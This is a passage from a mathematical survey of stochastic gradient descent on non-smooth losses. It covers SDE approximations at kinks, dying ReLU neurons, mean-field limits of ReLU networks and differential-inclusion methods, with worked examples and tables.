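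Law and colleagues use a similar walk, confined to one side of zero, to show that the long-run distribution at a sharp minimum need not be the exponential one that a diffusion model would predict. In their walk it is geometric. For other kinds of noise, the distribution solves an integral equation from queueing theory, and they do not expect a simple formula for it.

### Absolute and relative errors

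The lattice example is consistent with weak convergence. The approximation theorems do not apply to it, because the gradient jumps, but their conclusion still holds. A first-order weak approximation may be wrong by a constant times η, and the two mean distances differ by 0.25ηb. For the smooth test function θ², the long-run averages are 1.75η²b² and 1.125η²b², so the difference is of order η². Gradient flow, which stops at zero, is also within order η of SGD by both measures.

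These absolute errors are small because SGD and the SDE both stay within a few steps of zero. To see the shape of the distribution, we have to magnify it by 1/η by using test functions of θ/η. The derivatives of these functions grow as η shrinks, and so does the constant in a weak error bound, so the bound gives no useful limit on the error at this scale. At a smooth minimum, where magnifying by 1/√η is enough, the relative error of the SDE's long-run variance does go to zero with η.

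Unlimited time does not cause the trouble either. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) extends weak error bounds from a fixed time span to infinite time, and to the long-run distribution, for smooth problems that confine the weights to a bounded region. In the lattice example, the walk settles within a few dozen steps of getting near zero, and the relative error is present from then on.

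### One ReLU neuron

At a kink away from the minimum, the SDE can predict an outcome that SGD cannot produce. One example is a neuron with output max(0, w), a constant input of 1, and the squared loss with a factor of ½. The label y is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. The expected loss has a smooth minimum at w = 1 and a kink at w = 0.

For positive w and a batch of one, a step of SGD is

w ← (1 − η)w + ηy.

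For η below 1, this is a weighted average of the old weight and the label, as in linear regression with a single weight. A positive weight therefore stays positive, and one that starts between 0.1 and 1.9 stays in that interval.

The gradient noise is +0.9 or −0.9, so for positive w the SDE is

dw = (1 − w) dt + 0.9√η dW.

For negative w, the neuron outputs zero for every example, and the gradient and its noise both vanish. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the path eventually reaches w = 0 and stops there. Practitioners call such a neuron dead. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) uses regions like this, where the output does not depend on the weights, to show that SGD cannot recover once a whole network is inactive.

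The solution of the SDE is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process until it reaches zero, so we can compute the expected time it takes to get there. The table shows this time for a start at w = 1. The standard deviation is the long-run value the process would have without the kink.

| η | Distance to zero, in standard deviations | Steps until the neuron dies under the SDE | Under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 31 | Never |
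| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1,900 | Never |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 million | Never |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 390 billion | Never |

At η = 0.5 the error would make almost any prediction about training useless. The SDE gives a long-run loss of 0.905, the loss of a neuron that always outputs zero. Under SGD, w spreads evenly over the interval from 0.1 to 1.9, and the loss averages 0.54. At η = 0.05 the error does not matter in practice, because no training run lasts 390 billion steps.

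The time the SDE takes to reach zero grows roughly like e^(1.23/η). The probability that it reaches zero within a fixed time span therefore shrinks faster than any power of η, which makes it too small to show up in any weak error bound. The conflict appears only if training continues without limit at a fixed η.

Shorter steps with Gaussian noise would not keep the neuron active, because the error comes from the shape of the noise. With l = 2, for example, SVAG combines two batch gradients with the coefficients 1.37 and −0.37. If the first batch has the label 0.1 and the second 1.9, the combined gradient is that of an example with the label −0.56, a label that does not occur in the data. Enough such steps in a row push w below zero.

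With different labels, the SDE's prediction can be correct. If y is −0.5 or 2.5, the minimum is still at w = 1, but at η = 0.1, eleven labels of −0.5 in a row move the weight from 1 to below zero. With the original labels, a learning rate above 1 can also make the weight negative, because a step then overshoots the label. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) models dying neurons in real networks with an SDE that stops at zero. Such a model can be useful, but it predicts that neurons die even when no example in the data could cause it.

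### Rare events depend on the whole noise distribution

The exponent 1.23 comes from a general formula for Gaussian noise. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the mean number of steps SGD needs to reach the global minimum grows like e^(E/η). If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, E is 2/σ² times the height of the barrier SGD has to climb. For the neuron, the loss rises by ½ between w = 1 and w = 0, and σ² is 0.81, so E is (2/0.81) × ½ = 1.23.

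A test of the formula used a function of two weights with three minima, with 500 runs for each learning rate η. The logarithm of the mean waiting time grew linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one. Some runs fell into the deepest trap, so it determined the mean waiting time even though it was not on the direct route to the global minimum.

The exponent changes for other kinds of noise. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) derives it from log E[e^(p·ξ)], where ξ is the gradient noise and p is any vector. This function contains all the moments of the noise, whereas the SDE uses only the first two. In the ReLU example, no noise value can push the weight below 0.1, so the exponent for reaching zero is infinite, and the SDE makes large excursions far too common. In the lattice example, the tail exponent for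 SGD is the positive solution λ of ¾e^(−λ) + ¼e^λ = 1, which is ln 3 = 1.10 per step length. The SDE gives 4/3, which makes large excursions too rare.

Azizian and colleagues also explain why an SDE's closeness to SGD over a fixed time span does not yield SGD's long-run distribution when the loss has several minima. The SDE takes a time that grows exponentially in 1/η to settle into its long-run distribution, and the approximation error is no longer under control over that long a time. Their theorems do not cover kinks, because they require the loss to have two continuous derivatives. They also require noise that does not vanish anywhere, a condition that a dead neuron violates.

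### What is proved about long-run distributions

For smooth losses, it has been proved that the long-run distribution is close to a Gaussian with a spread of order √η when η is small. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, consider strongly convex losses with two derivatives and noise that does not depend on the weights. They show that the long-run distribution, magnified by 1/√η, approaches a Gaussian as η goes to zero, with the covariance that the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck picture predicts. With several weights, their proof generally assumes that a certain integral equation has only one solution.

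Chen and colleagues also propose a rule for other losses. The spread s(η) must be much larger than η, and the drift, after magnification by 1/s(η), must balance the noise. For a loss proportional to |θ|^p, this gives a spread of order η^(1/p). Their simulations with p = 4 agree with the predicted η^(1/4). The distribution there was not Gaussian, and its density fell like e^(−cy⁴) for some constant c. They prove nothing about kinks, and their rule breaks down there. A V-shaped minimum has p = 1, so the spread would be of order η, the same order as a step, and would not meet the condition that it be much larger than η.

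In a milder case, between the smooth valley and the V, the slope of the loss is continuous but its curvature jumps. With ReLU, this can happen at the kink of an example that the network fits exactly. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the spread in this case is still of order √η and that the magnified distribution still has a limit, although the limit need not be Gaussian.

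One example from Zhang and colleagues corresponds to the loss ¾θ² for positive θ and ¼θ² for negative θ, with noise of variance 1. As η shrinks, the weight's density approaches two halves of different Gaussians, with variance η/3 on the right and η on the left. The weight spends more time on the flatter side and travels further there, so its mean is about −0.34√η instead of zero. For a smooth loss, the mean is off by only order η. Zhang and colleagues remove most of the error by combining two runs. Quadrupling η doubles the error's leading term, so they cancel that term by doubling the mean from a run at η and subtracting the mean from a run at 4η.

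In this milder case, the limit depends only on the average update and the noise covariance at the minimum, so replacing the noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance doesn't change the limit. The proof groups the updates into blocks of about 1/√η steps. Within a block, the weight moves much less than its overall spread, so the drift hardly changes, while the summed noise is close to Gaussian. Near a V-shaped minimum no such block exists, because the weight crosses the whole region in a few steps. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that an average update always bring two different starting points closer together, because a jump in the gradient prevents this.

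*Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) notes that this general result has no explicit rate of convergence. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, prove a rate for updates that are close to linear at the minimum. The magnified distribution is then within order √η of a Gaussian in Wasserstein distance, even if the average update has bends elsewhere. Their result also allows correlated successive data points and noise that depends on the weights. If the bend lies at the minimum, they still prove convergence for correlated data, but without a rate.

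At a true V, the available theorems say less:

- **Location.** *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (2020) shows that the long-run distribution concentrates on the critical points as η goes to zero. It does not give the width or the shape.
- **Averages over time.** *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves, for non-smooth losses that grow at least quadratically far from the origin, that the long-run distribution is unique and that the average of many successive weights is asymptotically Gaussian. The individual weights need not be. The lattice example falls outside this theorem because its loss grows only linearly.
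- **Tails.** The exponential bounds of Law and colleagues apply, but they are only upper bounds. Law and colleagues think that θ/η probably converges in distribution, without proving it.

Nguyen and Yin (2021), in *Stochastic Approximation with Discontinuous Dynamics, Differential Inclusions, and Applications*, derive set-valued limits for such algorithms.

### Moving along a kink

With more than one weight, a kink forms a surface. If the gradient pushes the weights onto the surface from both sides, SGD hops across it while drifting along it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Discontinuity Across a Manifold* (Borkar, 2026) examines how fast SGD drifts when η is small.

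Let the average velocity be h⁺ on one side and h⁻ on the other, and let n⁺ and n⁻ be the speeds at which the two push towards the surface. For the weights to stay near the surface, these pushes must cancel on average, so SGD spends a share n⁻/(n⁺ + n⁻) of its steps on the first side and the rest on the second. The velocity along the surface is the average of h⁺ and h⁻, weighted by these shares. For example, if n⁺ = 3 and n⁻ = 1, SGD spends a quarter of its steps on the first side. If h⁺ also moves the weights along the surface at speed 1, and h⁻ moves them along it at speed 1 in the opposite direction, the weights drift at speed ½ in the direction that h⁻ moves them along the surface.

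The shares follow from balance alone, so the shape of the noise and the step length do not affect them. The drift along a kink therefore depends less on these details than the spread around it does. An ordinary ReLU loss is continuous, so its slope along the kink is the same on both sides, and any weighted average of the two gives that same slope. The shares matter only if the loss itself jumps at the kink or the update is not a plain gradient.

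Where several such surfaces intersect, the weights can approach from infinitely many directions, and balance between opposite directions no longer determines the average. Borkar instead uses the large-deviation results of Azizian and colleagues. As η goes to zero, the long-run distribution over directions should concentrate on a few minima, weighted by the curvature at each.

This part of the argument is less secure, because the results that Borkar borrows assume a loss with two continuous derivatives, and that assumption fails at a kink. Borkar also assumes that the minima are isolated and that the motion between directions has a well-behaved limit close to the intersection. The main theorem makes each minimum's weight proportional to the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, but the proof relies on Laplace's method, which gives the inverse square root of that determinant. The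 theorem as stated therefore favors sharp minima, whereas Laplace's method favors flat ones.

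## Restoring a limit for ReLU networks, and the evidence

There are two main ways to prove a limit theorem for a loss with kinks. One is to round off the kinks, prove the theorem for the rounded network and then remove the rounding. The other is to keep the kinks and let the gradient take a set of values at each one. Both give results for ReLU, but neither recovers an SDE driven by SGD's own gradient noise.

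### Rounding the kink and removing it again

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study a two-layer network with one input variable, in which each neuron contributes a·max(0, wx + b). They train it with squared loss, weight decay λ and a noisy version of SGD, in which each step of size ε also adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 2εν to every weight, where ν is the temperature.

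The mean-field theorem of Mei and colleagues covers this algorithm if a neuron's output is bounded and has four bounded derivatives in the weights. A ReLU neuron has neither property, so Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli change it in two ways:

- **Rounding.** The function log(1 + e^(τz))/τ, known as softplus, replaces max(0, z). It differs from ReLU by at most 0.69/τ, and its second derivative at zero is τ/4.
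- **Capping.** The weights a and w enter the output only up to a size of m, and the activation levels off at 2m².

They then take four limits, one after another:

1. The width N goes to infinity and ε goes to zero. The distribution ρ of the neurons follows the transport equation plus a diffusion term proportional to ν.
2. Training time goes to infinity. The distribution settles at the unique minimiser of a free energy, which is half the mean squared error, plus λ/2 times the mean squared size of the weights, plus ν∫ρ log ρ.
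3. The rounding disappears, as τ goes to infinity.
4. The temperature ν goes to zero while the cap m grows at least exponentially in 1/ν.

The third limit works because the minimiser has an explicit form. Its density at θ = (a, w, b) is proportional to e^(−Ψ(θ)/ν), with

Ψ(θ) = (1/n) ∑ₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ) ψ(xₖ; θ) + (λ/2)|θ|²,

where ψ is the neuron's contribution to the output. This formula contains the values of ψ but none of its derivatives, so sharpening the kink changes the density very little. The second derivative of each softplus neuron does turn into a spike, but the average over neurons turns the spikes back into an ordinary function. Apart from a small error due to the cap, the curvature of the output at x becomes

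f″(x) = ∫ a w² ρ(a, w, −wx) da dw,

which is a weighted count of the neurons whose kink lies at x. This is the averaging over neurons described earlier, and the added noise guarantees the smooth density that it needs.

In the fourth limit, this curvature vanishes everywhere except near a few points. The trained network therefore approaches a piecewise linear function with at most three bends between neighbouring training inputs, however many neurons it has.

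### Why so few kinks survive

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar extend this analysis to several input variables in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*. They also confirm that minimising the free energy for the rounded network and then letting τ go to infinity gives the same function, with the same second derivatives, as minimising it for the capped ReLU network directly.

To see why most kinks disappear, write u = (w, b) and consider one cell of the weight space, where the same training inputs activate the neuron. Let q be the sum of (f(xₖ) − yₖ)(xₖ, 1)/n over these inputs. Inside the cell, Ψ is a q·u + (λ/2)(a² + |u|²), and choosing the best a leaves

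(λ/2) (|u|² − (q·u)²/λ²).

Weight decay pulls the neuron towards zero, and the remaining errors pull it outwards. In directions where the bracket is positive, weight decay is stronger, and neurons shrink to zero as the temperature falls. Where the bracket is negative, neurons would grow to enormous weights, which the weight penalty rules out in the limit. Neurons can therefore keep a nonzero size only in directions where the two forces balance. A cell has either at most one such direction in its interior or at most two on its boundary, where the neuron's kink passes through a training input.

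For training inputs −2 and 2 with labels of equal size, the theorem allows kinks only at −½ and ½. A neuron that is active only at x = 2 has q proportional to (2, 1), so its weights line up with (2, 1) and its kink lies at −½. The kinks lie away from the data because the penalty also applies to the bias b.

In general, the number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups, one of which may be empty. For ten inputs in general position, the bound is 19 in one dimension and 91 in two. The bound does not depend on the width, but for 100 inputs in ten dimensions it is about 35 trillion, so it is of little use for realistic problems.

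### The order of the limits

These theorems do not allow the four limits to be taken in an arbitrary order. The error bound for the first limit is proportional to e^(Ct) times the square root of 1/N or ε, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. To train for an extra time of 1/C with the same guarantee, we need a network about 7.4 times as wide and steps about 1/7.4 as long. The constant C depends on the derivatives of the activation, which grow with τ, so the bound is useless if the limit that removes the rounding is taken first.

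Shevchenko and colleagues could not find a rate for the third limit, because their argument shows only that the difference goes to zero. The theorem therefore does not specify how sharp the rounding may be at a given width. They also warn that if the loss has several separate low regions, the time needed for the second limit can grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

A rough calculation shows when rounding is harmless. In the mean-field scaling, one step on an example with error e moves w by εea φ′(w·x)x. With softplus, the rate at which this movement changes with w can reach ε|ea||x|²τ/4, and a continuous-time model needs that number to be small. Suppose that |e|, |a| and |x| are all 1 and that we accept a value of 0.1:

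- With N = 10,000 and η = 1, ε is 0.0001. We can then use τ = 4,000, and the rounded activation is within 0.0002 of ReLU.
- If η grows in proportion to N so that ε stays at 0.1, we can use only τ = 4, and the activation differs from ReLU by up to 0.17.

Rounding therefore does little harm when steps are short and the noise averages out, but it does significant harm when gradient noise persists at infinite width.

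Near a V-shaped minimum, the order of the limits changes the resulting distribution. In the lattice example of the previous section, SGD stays at a root-mean-square distance of 1.3 steps from the kink. Rounding the kink by replacing |θ| with a parabola within 100 steps of zero raises the distance to about 7 steps. When η goes to zero at a fixed rounding, the distribution becomes Gaussian with a spread proportional to √η, but if the rounding disappears first, it stays geometric with a spread proportional to η.

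### What can fail when the cap goes

The fourth limit causes the most trouble, because without a cap, a few ReLU neurons with large weights can produce the same output as many with small weights. Suppose all neurons in a network have the same weights θ. If we multiply the weights of a fraction 1/K of the neurons by √K and set all other weights to zero, each remaining neuron contributes K times as much, so the output and the mean squared size of the weights stay the same. At zero temperature, the minimiser is therefore generally not unique.

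As K goes to infinity, almost all neurons sit at zero, and the distribution converges to one whose output is zero. The output is the same for every finite K but jumps in the limit. Standard existence proofs require that the free energy cannot jump upwards in this way. The cap ensures this by stopping large neurons from contributing more once their weights exceed m.

Liang and colleagues therefore do not assume that the joint limit of ν and m exists, and in 2026 they described its existence as an open question even for one input variable. Their results hold for any function that the trained networks approach along some sequence of temperatures and caps, and they prove that such sequences exist. For the result about directions, they also assume that the neurons' distribution converges in Wasserstein distance, which rules out the escape described above, but they have proved only a weaker kind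 of convergence. They require weight decay to stay positive in the limit, whereas Shevchenko and colleagues also allow it to vanish slowly.

The theorems in both papers depend on noise added to each neuron separately. SGD's own gradient noise averages out in the first limit, so these theorems cannot justify an SDE whose noise has covariance ηΣ.

### Sets in place of gradients

A differential inclusion avoids rounding altogether. At a kink it replaces the gradient with the Clarke subdifferential ∂L(θ), which contains every limit of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits. For L = |θ|, this set is {−1} to the left of zero, {1} to the right, and the whole interval [−1, 1] at zero. Gradient flow becomes

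dθ/dt ∈ −∂L(θ).

Starting from θ = 1, the solution moves to zero at speed 1 and stays there, because the set of velocities at zero includes 0.

In *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions*, Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman connect this equation to SGD with a constant learning rate. If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, then for almost every learning rate, SGD has probability zero of ever landing on a kink in the loss of the example it is using. The loss ½θ² shows why there are exceptions, since a learning rate of 1 sends every starting point to exactly zero. Apart from such exceptions, the slope that software assigns to ReLU at zero makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

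The random start is necessary. Suppose half the examples have the loss 2 max(0, θ) and the other half have the loss −2 max(0, −θ). The average loss is θ, which has slope 1 everywhere, so SGD should move steadily to the left. But if SGD starts at exactly zero and the software sets the slope of both losses to zero there, it never moves.

Their main theorem concerns a fixed span of training time. As η goes to zero, the path of SGD converges in probability to the set of solutions of the inclusion. This is weaker than convergence to gradient flow in several respects:

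- **Uniqueness.** The inclusion can have many solutions from one starting point. For L = −|θ| and a start at zero, a solution may wait for any length of time and then leave in either direction. The theorem does not determine which solution SGD follows.
- **Rate.** The theorem gives no bound on the distance at a particular learning rate.
- **Noise.** The inclusion is deterministic, so it replaces gradient flow and not the SDE. In the lattice example it correctly predicts that the weight goes to zero, but not how far SGD then strays.

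The conditions are also harder to meet for ReLU networks than the motivation suggests. The fixed-time theorem requires gradients that grow at most linearly with the weights, but under squared loss they grow faster when both layers are trained. Bianchi and colleagues give conditions under which SGD ends up near the critical points in the long run, but these fail when all activations are ReLU. One condition requires the loss to be smooth outside some ball, and ReLU creates kinks at every distance from the origin. To fix this, they project the weights back onto a ball after each step and add a small random perturbation, though the projection can create new resting points on the ball's surface.

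### Inclusions with noise

Nguyen and Yin do obtain a limit with noise, for step sizes aₙ that shrink to zero. Suppose the weights θₙ converge to θ*, and magnify the remaining distance as U = (θₙ − θ*)/√aₙ. Under their conditions, U approaches a solution of the stochastic differential inclusion

dU ∈ [AU + T(U)] dt + √Σ dW,

where A comes from the smooth part of the update and the set T(U) from the part with jumps. If aₙ = 1/n, the proof gives an extra drift of ½U, although the printed theorem attaches this term to the other type of step size.

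The theorem requires that the set of possible average updates at θ* contain only zero, which excludes a V-shaped minimum. If the slopes on the two sides are ±g, the drift of U has size g/√aₙ, which grows without limit as aₙ shrinks. Nguyen and Yin apply their results to the lasso, a regression method with a penalty proportional to |θ| that sets many weights to exactly zero. But if a weight is zero at the solution, the set of possible average updates there is an interval, so the convergence theorem for U does not apply.

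Another condition needs correcting because only T = 0 satisfies it as written. It requires T to scale in proportion to U and all values of T to lie in one fixed ball. The intended requirement is probably that T be bounded on each bounded region.

Stochastic inclusions also appear in work on Langevin dynamics, where noise of constant strength acts equally in all directions. Difonzo, Kungurtsev and Mareček (2022), in *Stochastic Langevin Differential Inclusions with Applications to Machine Learning*, study

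dX ∈ −∂L(X) dt + √(2σ) dW.

They select one element of the set at every point so that the drift is Lipschitz on each piece between the kinks. An existing theorem on SDEs with jumps in the drift then provides a solution. They also prove that the solution's distribution approaches the minimiser of a free energy. For L = |X|, the long-run density is proportional to e^(−|x|/σ). The value of the drift at zero does not matter, because the noise keeps the path from spending any time there.

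Difonzo and colleagues name ReLU networks as a motivation, but to link such losses to piecewise Lipschitz drifts, they assume that the gradient is Lipschitz outside some ball. Their approach is too general for them to determine how fast the distribution settles. They also do not compare the inclusion with SGD, whose noise varies with the weights and disappears for a dead neuron.

### Smooth theories in ReLU experiments

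Experiments suggest that the theories apply more widely than their theorems prove. De Bortoli and colleagues, Demir and Doğan, and the SVAG tests all used ReLU networks, which are not smooth, yet the results mostly agreed with theories that assume smoothness.

These comparisons concern accuracies, test errors and histograms of weights, which all average over many neurons or examples. The equations behind them use the average gradient and the covariance of its noise, both of which contain the slope φ′ but not its derivative. With enough varied examples, averaging smooths the jumps in φ′, so the formulas remain usable even where the proofs no longer apply. None of these experiments measures how far SGD strays from a V-shaped minimum, where the exact example in the previous section shows that the SDE is wrong.

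The work on piecewise linear solutions allows a more specific test, because it predicts where kinks should appear. Shevchenko and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons, in some cases without weight decay or added noise. The learned functions had only a few kinks, some of them away from the training inputs. In one case, the learned function had two kinks although one would have been enough to fit the data. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on two symmetric data points and found the kinks where their theorem places them. With two input variables, the weights of 1,000 neurons lined up along a few directions.

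This supports the idea that rounding and capping help with the proof but do not change the outcome. However, the evidence comes only from small problems and covers the end of training rather than the random path that leads there.

### Where the second derivative matters

The situation is different for theories that differentiate the gradient. *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) describes full-batch gradient descent when the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion while the width and depth stay fixed. At each step, the first-layer weights behave like functions of Gaussian variables, and the deeper weights are almost deterministic. The theory also provides an algorithm that estimates the test error during training without needing the function that produced the labels.

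Since gradient descent uses the same examples at every step, the prediction on a training example responds to that example's own earlier gradients. This makes the training error differ from the test error. To calculate the response, we need to know how an example's gradient changes with its preactivation z. For a single neuron with output φ(z) and squared loss, the derivative is

φ′(z)² + (φ(z) − y) φ″(z).

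For ReLU, software normally returns zero for φ″, and the second term disappears.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, let w have length 1, and let the labels have mean ȳ and be independent of the inputs. The average gradient in the direction of w is the left-hand side of

E[(φ(z) − y) φ′(z) z] = E[φ′(z)²] + E[(φ(z) − y) φ″(z)],

and the right-hand side follows from integration by parts. The left-hand side contains only the first derivative, and for ReLU it equals 0.50 − 0.40ȳ. On the right-hand side, the first term is 0.50. The second term is −0.40ȳ, and all of it comes from the kink. If ȳ = 2, the true value is −0.30, so gradient descent makes w longer. Setting φ″ to zero gives 0.50, which predicts that w becomes shorter.

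Both sides describe the same network and gradient. A calculation based on the left-hand side works for ReLU unchanged, but one based on the right-hand side has to include the curvature concentrated at the kink. If an algorithm omits this term at every step, the errors can build up during training.

Softplus has the curvature that ReLU lacks, but the amount of rounding has to suit the number of examples. The average of φ″ should be 0.399, the density of the preactivations at zero. The table shows the average of softplus's second derivative over 1,000 random examples.

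| τ | Average estimate of the curvature | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.393 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.399 | 0.26 |
| ReLU, with φ″ set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Too much rounding makes the estimate too low, while too little makes it noisy because only a few examples fall close enough to the kink to contribute. The value of τ that minimizes the mean squared error grows only as the fifth root of the number of examples, from about 8 for a thousand examples to about 30 for a million.
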